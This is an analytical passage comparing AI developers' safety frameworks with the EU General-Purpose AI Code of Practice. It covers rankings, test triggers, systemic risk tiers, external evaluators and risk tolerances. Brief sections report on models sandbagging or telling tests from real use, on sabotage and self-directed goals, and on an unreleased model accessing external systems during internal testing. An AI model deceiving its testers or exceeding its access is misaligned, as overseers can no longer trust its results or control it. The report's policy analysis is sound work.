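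SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third in the ranking. The researchers disclose this wherever it matters, but an assessor with no such connection would have been preferable. Anthropic's first place is based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced with a complete rewrite in February 2026, after the assessment period.

### How weighting and evidence change a ranking

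Anthropic's one-point lead over second-placed OpenAI depends on how much weight governance gets. The table shows the four group scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The last column averages the three groups other than governance.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
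| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |

Without governance, OpenAI leads by more than three points. The order reverses if governance counts for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. The Code devotes one of its ten commitments to responsibility inside the company, although SaferAI's governance group also includes audits and transparency, which the Code covers elsewhere. A scorer who weighted each commitment equally might well have put OpenAI first while making the same judgements about both companies.

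Leaving out weights does not solve the problem. Alaga and colleagues proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven unweighted criteria, and acknowledged the lack of weighting as a limitation because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. When comparing frameworks with the Code, it is safer to report the verdict on each requirement and give no total.

Meta's position varies much more between rankings. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind scored 20%, as it did in SaferAI's study, but Meta scored only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also put Google DeepMind well ahead, with 2.08 points to Meta's 1.10. The difference was smaller in July 2026, when the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat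 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but Google DeepMind was still third.

The scorers used different evidence. Stein-Perlman collected public information on what companies were doing about safety, weighted each category by importance, and stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The institute's index also covers far more than frameworks. Google DeepMind benefits when a scorer counts published safety research and model cards. SaferAI's researchers counted only the framework, where Meta made more explicit promises. Meta published scenarios showing how a model could lead to each catastrophe it wanted to prevent, and gave more detail on how it would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion, writing for instance that it might update its safety cases "if deemed necessary".

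This explains why Meta caught up with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study better than it explains why Meta finished ahead. Meta scored higher on analysing risks and Google DeepMind scored higher on treating them, but these differences almost cancel out, and the two companies tie on the rounded scores without governance. Meta's lead comes from a three-point advantage on governance, where both companies scored badly, so it isn't good evidence that Meta manages risk better.

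Percentages from different scorecards also do not share a scale. Stein-Perlman announced a redesigned AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, and one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. SaferAI's written definitions partly answer that question for its own study, but they do not make its 20% for Google DeepMind equivalent to the 20% at AI Lab Watch.

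Even nearly identical checklists can produce very different results a few months apart. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 57% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 13%. Between the two assessments, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final one, but the criteria also changed, from defining a tolerance for "most" risks to defining one for "all" of them. xAI had set a limit for misuse but none for loss of control, so the stricter wording lowered its score. The totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop came from changes in xAI's framework.

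### Working one requirement through: when to test

The Code's rule on trigger points is a good test of how far SaferAI's scores can substitute for a crosswalk. The Code uses "and/or" to join its examples of trigger points, which include time, training compute and development stages, so a signatory may choose among them.

SaferAI's nearest criterion is "evaluation frequency". To earn full marks, a framework must commit the company to repeating its evaluations both at fixed intervals and as training scales up, and must give clear reasons for the schedule. Only Anthropic scored 100%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or below. The table's last column compares some of the promises with the Code.

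| Company | When the framework calls for testing | SaferAI's score | Comparison with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | 100% | Clear triggers based on compute and time |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | 90% | Clear triggers based on time and performance |
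| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% | Clear trigger based on time |
| Magic | Every three months | 50% | Clear trigger based on time |
| Google DeepMind | "Regular" evaluations with no set interval | 10% | Too vague to identify a trigger |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to deployed models | 0% | Triggers based on development stage, loosely defined |

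"Effective compute" measures training computation and also counts efficiency gains. G42 scored 50%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere scored 0%.

Amazon's result shows the difference between the two standards most clearly. SaferAI gave Amazon no credit because its policy states no interval between tests. But the Code suggests development stages as possible trigger points, and Amazon names several. Amazon falls short of the Code because its wording is too vague about how often it tests during training and which updates are major enough to require new tests. It would also need to justify its choice of trigger points. Amazon could fix these shortcomings by adding a few sentences, since its policy already has the right structure.

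SaferAI's criterion covers evaluations with "maximal elicitation", in which testers try hard to draw out everything a model can do, whereas the trigger points in Measure 1.2 are for lighter tests. A company that ran a quick automated check every week and described it properly could satisfy the Code on this point and still score close to zero on SaferAI's criterion.

Anthropic's old rule governed its comprehensive assessments, so it required more at each trigger than the Code does. It is less certain that it required them often enough. A company that tests thoroughly every six months and does nothing in between could miss a sudden jump in ability for most of that time. Under the Code, the signatory chooses the "appropriate" points, and the AI Office can question the choice.

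The scores also do not measure how often companies test. Magic promised to run evaluations twice as often as Microsoft promised to, but scored 25 points lower.

Whether OpenAI has a gap, and what kind, depends on which document is compared with the Code. SaferAI's researchers found it unclear from the Preparedness Framework how often OpenAI would run evaluations during development and after deployment. In the later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes only that it "may" run light evaluations, so the gap there is the optional wording. The fuller framework for the EU may have no gap.

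### Scores, commentary and companies' own accounts

When the same outside reviewers score twelve documents against the same criteria and publish their reasons, readers can compare companies consistently and challenge individual verdicts. But scoring is a poor way to decide which differences matter, because it reduces every criterion to a percentage. It also covers only what companies have published.

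Expert commentary can help readers judge which gaps matter most, which a table of scores does not show. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written two days after the Code came out, Henry Papadatos plausibly argued that one of the Code's major advances was to make companies model and estimate risk. The Code requires a company to work out the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then how likely and how severe the harm would be. According to Papadatos, companies at the time mostly compared test results with capability thresholds.

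But Papadatos did not set the Code's requirements against passages from each framework, so readers cannot check many of the comparisons from the article alone. Some details were also wrong. Papadatos wrote that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", which it does not, and described publishing summaries of frameworks and Model Reports as a general duty, although the Code requires it only where necessary. Other statements soon went out of date. Papadatos observed that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks that the Code names, but about ten weeks later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

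The article and the SaferAI study are not independent. Papadatos co-authored the study, two of its other co-authors commented on drafts of the article, and Papadatos had also given feedback on the Code while it was being written. These ties don't make the criticism of company frameworks wrong, but agreement between the article and the study should not count as two separate confirmations.

Companies' own mappings draw on knowledge that outsiders lack. A developer can cite internal procedures, test records and contracts, and explain how it interprets an ambiguous Measure. It can also select favorable passages and record a partial match as a full one. A mapping therefore shows how a company interprets its duties, but it cannot establish that the interpretation is right or that staff follow it. Even for showing the company's interpretation, it is useful only if it ties each commitment to a particular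 law, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework often fails to do.

Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to grade a framework: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study in which graders can revise their marks after discussing them in a workshop, and an audit. Surveys and Delphi studies can reduce the influence of any one person's judgement, but their participants may still have only the public text. An auditor would also see confidential documents and interview key staff, so they could check whether a company that promises a test every six months has carried one out. For signatories of the Code, the AI Office can do some of this itself, using the Commission's powers to demand information.

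## Which risks must be covered and how they must be analysed

Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code require signatories to identify the systemic risks their models pose and to assess how likely and severe the harm could be. Every signatory must analyse the four risks named in the Code and search for any others.

### The four named risks

The safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines the four risks in an appendix:

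- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and models that create or improve other AI on their own.
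- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A signatory must analyse each of these risks before concluding that it is low, even if it believes its model is harmless in that respect. The definitions exclude small-scale harm. For example, a chatbot that talks one customer into an unwise purchase is not covered, because the manipulation must target a large population or high-stakes decision-makers.

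### Searching for other risks

To find further risks, a signatory first lists possible risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The signatory then examines what each risk might come from, such as something the model can do, a tendency to resist changes to its goals, the tools it can use or the number of people using it. Finally, the signatory keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

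This last step could remove much of the list. For instance, if much weaker models can produce non-consensual intimate images just as well, a signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, even though the Code mentions it as an example.

The signatory must also search for surprises in the model itself, by including open-ended testing in its evaluations.

Company frameworks were weakest at finding unknown risks, and none of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues studied scored above 10% on this. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to discover new kinds of risk.

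This score understates how close Meta was to the Code. In its comparison of company policies with the Code, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new assessments if they find any. These workshops resemble the Code's step of listing possible risks. SaferAI's criterion, however, concerns open-ended red-teaming, which the Code also requires and workshops cannot replace. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, but did not explain how.

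### Coverage of the four risks since 2025

Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that no framework comprehensively covered all four risks. The gaps differed between companies. Anthropic lacked a full approach to cyber offence and left out manipulation, while Meta left out loss of control. Anthropic had considered highly persuasive models and decided, after consulting experts, that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), three months before the Code made it compulsory to cover harmful manipulation.

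By the time of the SaferAI study, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies with a framework that touched on all four risks. Its coverage of loss of control was still tentative. The company described its capability levels for misaligned models as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". A signatory that took the same approach under the Code would name the risk but do little of the required analysis.

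Most companies also gave little reason for what they left out. Cohere was an exception. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomous and self-replicating AI, because it considered the research on them methodologically immature. That reason would not satisfy the Code, whose precautionary principle treats missing or poor data as a reason for more care.

On paper, Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks now address all four risks, but their voluntary policies still do not, so reading only the policies is misleading. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading developers' cyber thresholds and found that Anthropic had none. That is correct for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which postponed a decision on cyberattacks in version 2.2 and dropped the category in version 3.0, but the comparison leaves out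 Anthropic's compliance framework.

### From a scenario to an estimate

For each systemic risk, the Code requires three analyses that build on one another. A risk scenario describes a situation in which the risk results in harm. Risk modelling sets out the steps that would lead to that harm, and risk estimation assesses its probability and severity.

One scenario in Meta's framework, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce, shows how this works for cyber offence. An attacker uses a model to break into a company whose software is fully up to date and whose staff log in with more than a password. The model runs the whole attack by itself, and the attacker holds the company's systems to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets.

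To model this risk, a developer would break the attack into stages. The attacker first has to get in, either by tricking an employee (phishing) or by exploiting a software flaw, then gain wider access rights, move through the network to the valuable data, and finally copy the data or lock the systems. Anterola and colleagues give a way to calculate the attack's chance of success. Entry fails only if both methods fail. Every later stage must also succeed, so the developer multiplies the probability of entry by the probability of each later stage, given that the earlier stages worked.

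To estimate the risk, the developer multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average harm per success. It does this once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that phishing works | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that exploiting a flaw works | 10% | 20% |
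| Chance of getting in by either method | 28% | 44% |
| Chance of gaining wider access rights | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of reaching the valuable data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of copying the data or locking the systems | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average harm per success | €2 million | €2 million |
| Expected harm per year | €56 million | €264 million |

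In this example, the AI model adds €208 million of expected harm a year. It makes each stage only slightly easier, or no easier, but the improvements multiply. Combined with twice as many attempts, they make the expected harm nearly five times as high. A test of any single stage would have missed most of this increase. Developers can also use the model of the attack to decide what to test. Meta, for example, linked its scenario to whether an AI model can reliably solve complex hacking exercises at the level of a professional.

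The estimate also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

The Code does not require arithmetic like this. A signatory may express its estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, as a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable because the real numbers are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth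 of that estimate. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to set any numerical threshold.

Even so, a rough number with stated assumptions is more useful to a regulator than a word like "moderate". An official who doubts that phishing works 30% of the time can challenge that assumption and recalculate the risk.

By 2025, companies had made some progress on risk modelling but almost none on risk estimation. In the SaferAI study, Meta, which had published scenarios, scored 41% for risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. xAI listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and said its models must not give substantial help with them, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI had not combined these steps into full scenarios.

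None of the twelve companies published probability and severity scores for its risk models, though Cohere and Nvidia came close. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and Nvidia had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability. Neither connected its ratings to scenarios, so a reader could not tell what chain of events a rating referred to.

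A signatory that doesn't publish its scores may still be meeting the Code's requirement. It must send its estimates to the AI Office in its Model Report, but any public summary only has to describe the results at a high level.

### What counts as a proper test

Estimates like these depend on knowing what a model can do, and the Code sets strict standards for the tests in a full assessment. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. For the ransom attack, that means giving the model the tools and instructions a capable criminal group would. The testing team should also have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, since a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker might later unlock. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

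Signatories must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. This is becoming harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The Code asks for state-of-the-art methods against such deception, but these may not be good enough. A signatory therefore has reason to treat a reassuring test result with caution when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

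### Independent external evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves, because a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. These outside evaluators must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and the signatory must give them adequate access, information and time.

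The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that is no more dangerous than a reference model whose risks the signatory has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A model on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. A company could therefore avoid external testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested. The exception covers only models that are no more capable than existing ones, so it should not exempt a new frontier model.

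The second exception applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

External scrutiny continues after release. The signatory must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to a version with minimal safeguards and, where available, to its written reasoning. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

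Developers had promised much less. Outside experts did contribute to their work. xAI, for example, consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND on its list of critical steps, but this was advice on what to test for rather than testing of its model. Of the companies in the SaferAI study, only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to check safeguards against misuse, and neither committed to using it.

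The AI Office is still working out who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. It plans to score evaluators on expertise and independence, and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The workshop report, published in October, gives only the AI Office's current views, which may change.

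The standard for evaluators will also affect how often companies can use the second exception. If the AI Office sets a very high standard, few organisations will qualify, and more companies will be able to show that they looked for an evaluator and found none. If it sets a low standard, companies can choose evaluators who are unlikely to find many problems.

The field is so small that independence is difficult. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat tests for the AI Office as part of a group that also includes SaferAI and GovAI. SaferAI and GovAI publish some of the main criticism of how companies manage risk. They now have a financial relationship with the regulator whose rules they assess, though this does not make their criticism wrong.

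### Why biological risk tests are hard to compare

Even a well-run test is of limited use to a regulator who cannot compare its results with those of other companies. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that this was a problem for biological risk, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose one company reports that novices with its model did twice as well on a laboratory task as novices with a search engine, and another reports that its model outscored most experts on a written exam. Both results are worrying, but they do not show which model is more dangerous. The Code requires companies to explain how they scored each test, but it does not require them to use the same tests.

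GovAI also found that companies have mostly tested models as ordinary customers receive them, and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which approved users may get a version with fewer restrictions. It added that the AI Office sees little of how companies monitor and respond to warning signs, before or after release.

The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. It wants companies to:

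- assess the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes to monitor biological risk after release, escalate concerns and report incidents;
- report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much help a model gives with biological tasks.

The last of these recommendations would do most to make results comparable, provided companies also agreed on what to measure. Even with a shared form, the AI Office could not reliably compare results from different tests. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

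Safeguards have a similar problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether they work or how they compare across models. This matters more as models improve, because the case for releasing a more capable model can depend largely on its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

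### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use a new model internally before selling it, including to help build the next one. Papadatos argued that the Code does not cover models used only for internal research, because the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. He called this a crucial gap for loss-of-control risk, since a model doing AI research inside a company could cause serious harm without reaching a customer.

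The Code's wording contradicts this claim for models that a company later releases. A signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must describe how the signatory has used the model, including to develop and oversee other models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main phase of training. Versions the provider develops from that run count as the same model, and the provider must assess their risks continuously.

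A company might start pre-training a model in January, give it to its own researchers in May and release it in October. The company must run lighter tests at its chosen trigger points from the start, and must judge the risks acceptable before its researchers begin using the model. METR's sample framework shows how a company could do this, with tests before new teams get access to a model and before the model runs significant internal operations.

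Protection is still weaker before release. The Code requires the full assessment, with external evaluators, only before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office normally receives the Model Report around then. In the example, the researchers could use the model for five months before anyone outside the company checked its judgement.

Papadatos's argument is much stronger for a model that is never put on the market and does not share a pre-training run with one that is, because the full assessment and the Model Report are both tied to a market launch. Both sides can cite Recital 97 of the AI Act, which says that the duties should not apply to some purely internal uses, but also that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. California's SB 53 is clearer, since it requires large developers to cover internal deployment in their published frameworks.

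A model can cause problems before it is released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing that year.

The AI Office has begun to look at how outsiders could examine such models. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Among other things, they might examine models that the company uses only internally. The workshop could produce a method for checking these models, but it cannot extend the AI Act to models the Act does not cover.

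## Systemic risk acceptance criteria

Once a signatory has estimated how likely and severe a harm could be, it has to decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. Commitment 4 of the Code requires the signatory to write its rules for acceptable risk into its framework, justify them, and apply them to each model.

Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, counted this among the Code's advances because companies must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable. Otherwise they would decide close to release, when the commercial pressure to approve a finished model is greatest.

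### From tiers to a decision

Measure 4.1 first requires signatories to define measurable levels of danger for each systemic risk, called systemic risk tiers, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. Signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

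The tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are a typical example:

- Tier 1: the model gives little more help than a search engine, or gives experts minor help.
- Tier 2: the model gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat.
- Tier 3: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention.

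For a model at Tier 2, Tier 3 is the level still to watch for.

The signatory must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It might decide, for example, to release a Tier 2 model only if the safeguards reliably keep novices from getting dangerous help. The framework must describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must also judge the model's overall risk, because a model could fall just below the limit for each of several risks and still be too dangerous.

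If tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies for all signatories. For example, a signatory could use other criteria for concentration of power, but it must use tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must act. It can keep the model off the market, restrict who may use it and how, or withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The framework must state whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision.

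### Leaving a margin for error

A signatory must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The Code gives three main reasons: a model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may find ways around the safeguards. The Code does not set a size for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. It also regards test results as the minimum a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more.

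Anthropic's first policy included a numerical safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer", measured by how much further a model could be scaled up. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but expected it might need numerical predictions later.

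The margin matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under OpenAI's approach, the same doubt could have put the model above the threshold. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic took the important precaution of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, but any other requirement that depended on the threshold did not apply.

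### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk for which a signatory has defined tiers, Measure 1.1 requires it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must also make its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimate.

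These forecasts are useful because safeguards take time to build. If a company expects to reach Tier 3 between March and September 2028 and needs nine months to prepare the safeguards, it should start by June 2027. If it waited for a test to show that the model had reached Tier 3, it would have to choose between a long delay and inadequate protection.

A forecast could also embarrass a company if it turned out to be wrong. The Code reduces this problem by recognising that information about future developments may change. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no forecasts, but it is a public summary and does not have to include them. METR's sample framework has a separate section for forecasts.

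### Capability thresholds, risk tolerance and acceptance criteria

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and a risk tolerance describes how much harm a company will accept and how likely that harm may be. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Acceptance criteria are the rules a company uses to make a decision based on its evidence. They can rely on capability thresholds, a risk tolerance or both.

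Suppose a company finds that its model can help a novice make a known pathogen. The model has crossed a capability threshold, but the company may still be able to release it safely if its safeguards work. If the company had a risk tolerance, it would estimate the remaining risk and compare it with that limit. Otherwise, it might require that expert testers fail to get past the safeguards in 1,000 hours of trying. Outsiders could check whether the testers had failed, but they would not learn from the result how much risk the company was accepting.

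A definition of severe harm is not by itself a risk tolerance, which also limits how likely the harm may be. xAI's August 2025 framework defined severe harm from misuse as more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It did not specify how likely such an event could be before xAI would consider the risk too high.

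The missing probability makes an enormous difference. If a company accepts a 1 in 100 chance each year of an event that kills 100 people, it accepts one expected death a year:

100 deaths × 1/100 = 1 expected death a year

If it accepts a chance of only 1 in 100,000, the figure is a thousand times lower:

100 deaths × 1/100,000 = 0.001 expected deaths a year

Both figures are minimums, so an event that kills a million people also meets xAI's definition. Two companies could therefore use the definition and accept very different amounts of risk.

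Aviation regulators specify both severity and probability. According to Papadatos, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic accidents to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The agency defines a catastrophic accident as a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

### What companies offered in 2025

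None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. On the criteria for setting a tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Companies did better at describing the harms they wanted to avoid, with eight of the twelve scoring at least 25%.

Meta scored 75% for its descriptions because it listed catastrophic outcomes for each risk it covered, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. It also had a fairly clear decision rule, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Meta would withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic scenario and release one that did not. It would stop development if the model could "uniquely enable" a complete scenario. This is close to the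 kind of rule the Code requires, although much depends on how Meta interprets "significant" and "uniquely".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This threshold is much higher than xAI's but, like xAI's, has no probability attached. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI 10% on combining severity with probability. They gave Meta the same score for hoping that its framework would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits, which seems generous.

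xAI had numerical limits for its models as well as its definition of harm. As the Future of Life Institute reports, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These limits are easy to check, but they do not establish that the risk is acceptable. A model could lie in 49% of the cases on MASK and still pass. If restricted questions each had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one.

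xAI did not connect either number to a particular scenario or to stronger safeguards. Its draft framework from February 2025 had included a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, which could have provided a better check than the numbers alone. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the final version.

Google DeepMind linked its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define those terms. It considered the levels for misaligned models exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". But the Code requires tiers for four risks, including loss of control, so Google could not take the same position in the framework it maintains as a signatory.

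Anthropic also admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more detailed list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. Security is a good reason not to publish such a list, but the AI Office would need to see it, or something similar, to judge whether Anthropic's tiers were measurable.

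Companies also revealed little about how they chose their limits. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned using relevant research and information from industry forums.

### How much was missing from the frameworks

Whether most frameworks lacked what Commitment 4 requires depends on how one interprets the Commitment. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities and lets signatories decide whether to include risk estimates in them. The Future of Life Institute's comparison summarises the Measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which could suggest that every signatory needs a numerical risk tolerance.

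| Element | Does Measure 4.1 require it? | What the frameworks contained in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels defined by capability | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had graded levels. Google DeepMind mostly had a single level for each dangerous ability. |
| Measurable levels | Yes | Many companies used vague terms. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. |
| Reasons why the levels and safeguards keep risk acceptable | Yes | No company scored above 50%, and six scored 10% or less. |
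| A maximum probability for a given severity of harm | No | No company had one. |

The scores come from Stelling and colleagues, whose criteria differ somewhat from the Code's. In particular, a tier can be measurable without containing a number. For example, a developer can test whether a model solves hacking exercises at a professional level, but it must decide how much help is meaningful before it can test for "meaningful uplift".

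Some companies had set more precise thresholds. OpenAI's highest level for AI self-improvement included making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But in 2025, Google DeepMind replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one shared, less precise definition.

The leading companies had tiers similar to the Code's, but they often lacked a clear way to measure them, and gave little reason to believe that the safeguards at each tier would be enough. The second shortcoming is more serious, because a company can define a threshold precisely and still set it at the wrong level.

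The Code still requires a signatory to estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and take the estimate into account. If a signatory estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills hundreds of people and calls that acceptable, the AI Office learns that the signatory tolerates that level of risk. But the signatory did not have to commit to that limit beforehand, and it could accept a higher risk for its next model if it could justify doing so.

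### OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer criteria

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code's structure much more closely. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, adds safety margins, and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. But it does not define those acceptable levels. Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but like xAI, it gives no maximum probability for such an incident.

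The public text also does not specify which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI may specify them in the fuller framework it gives to the AI Office, but a reader of the public version cannot predict what the company would do with a model at Tier 2.

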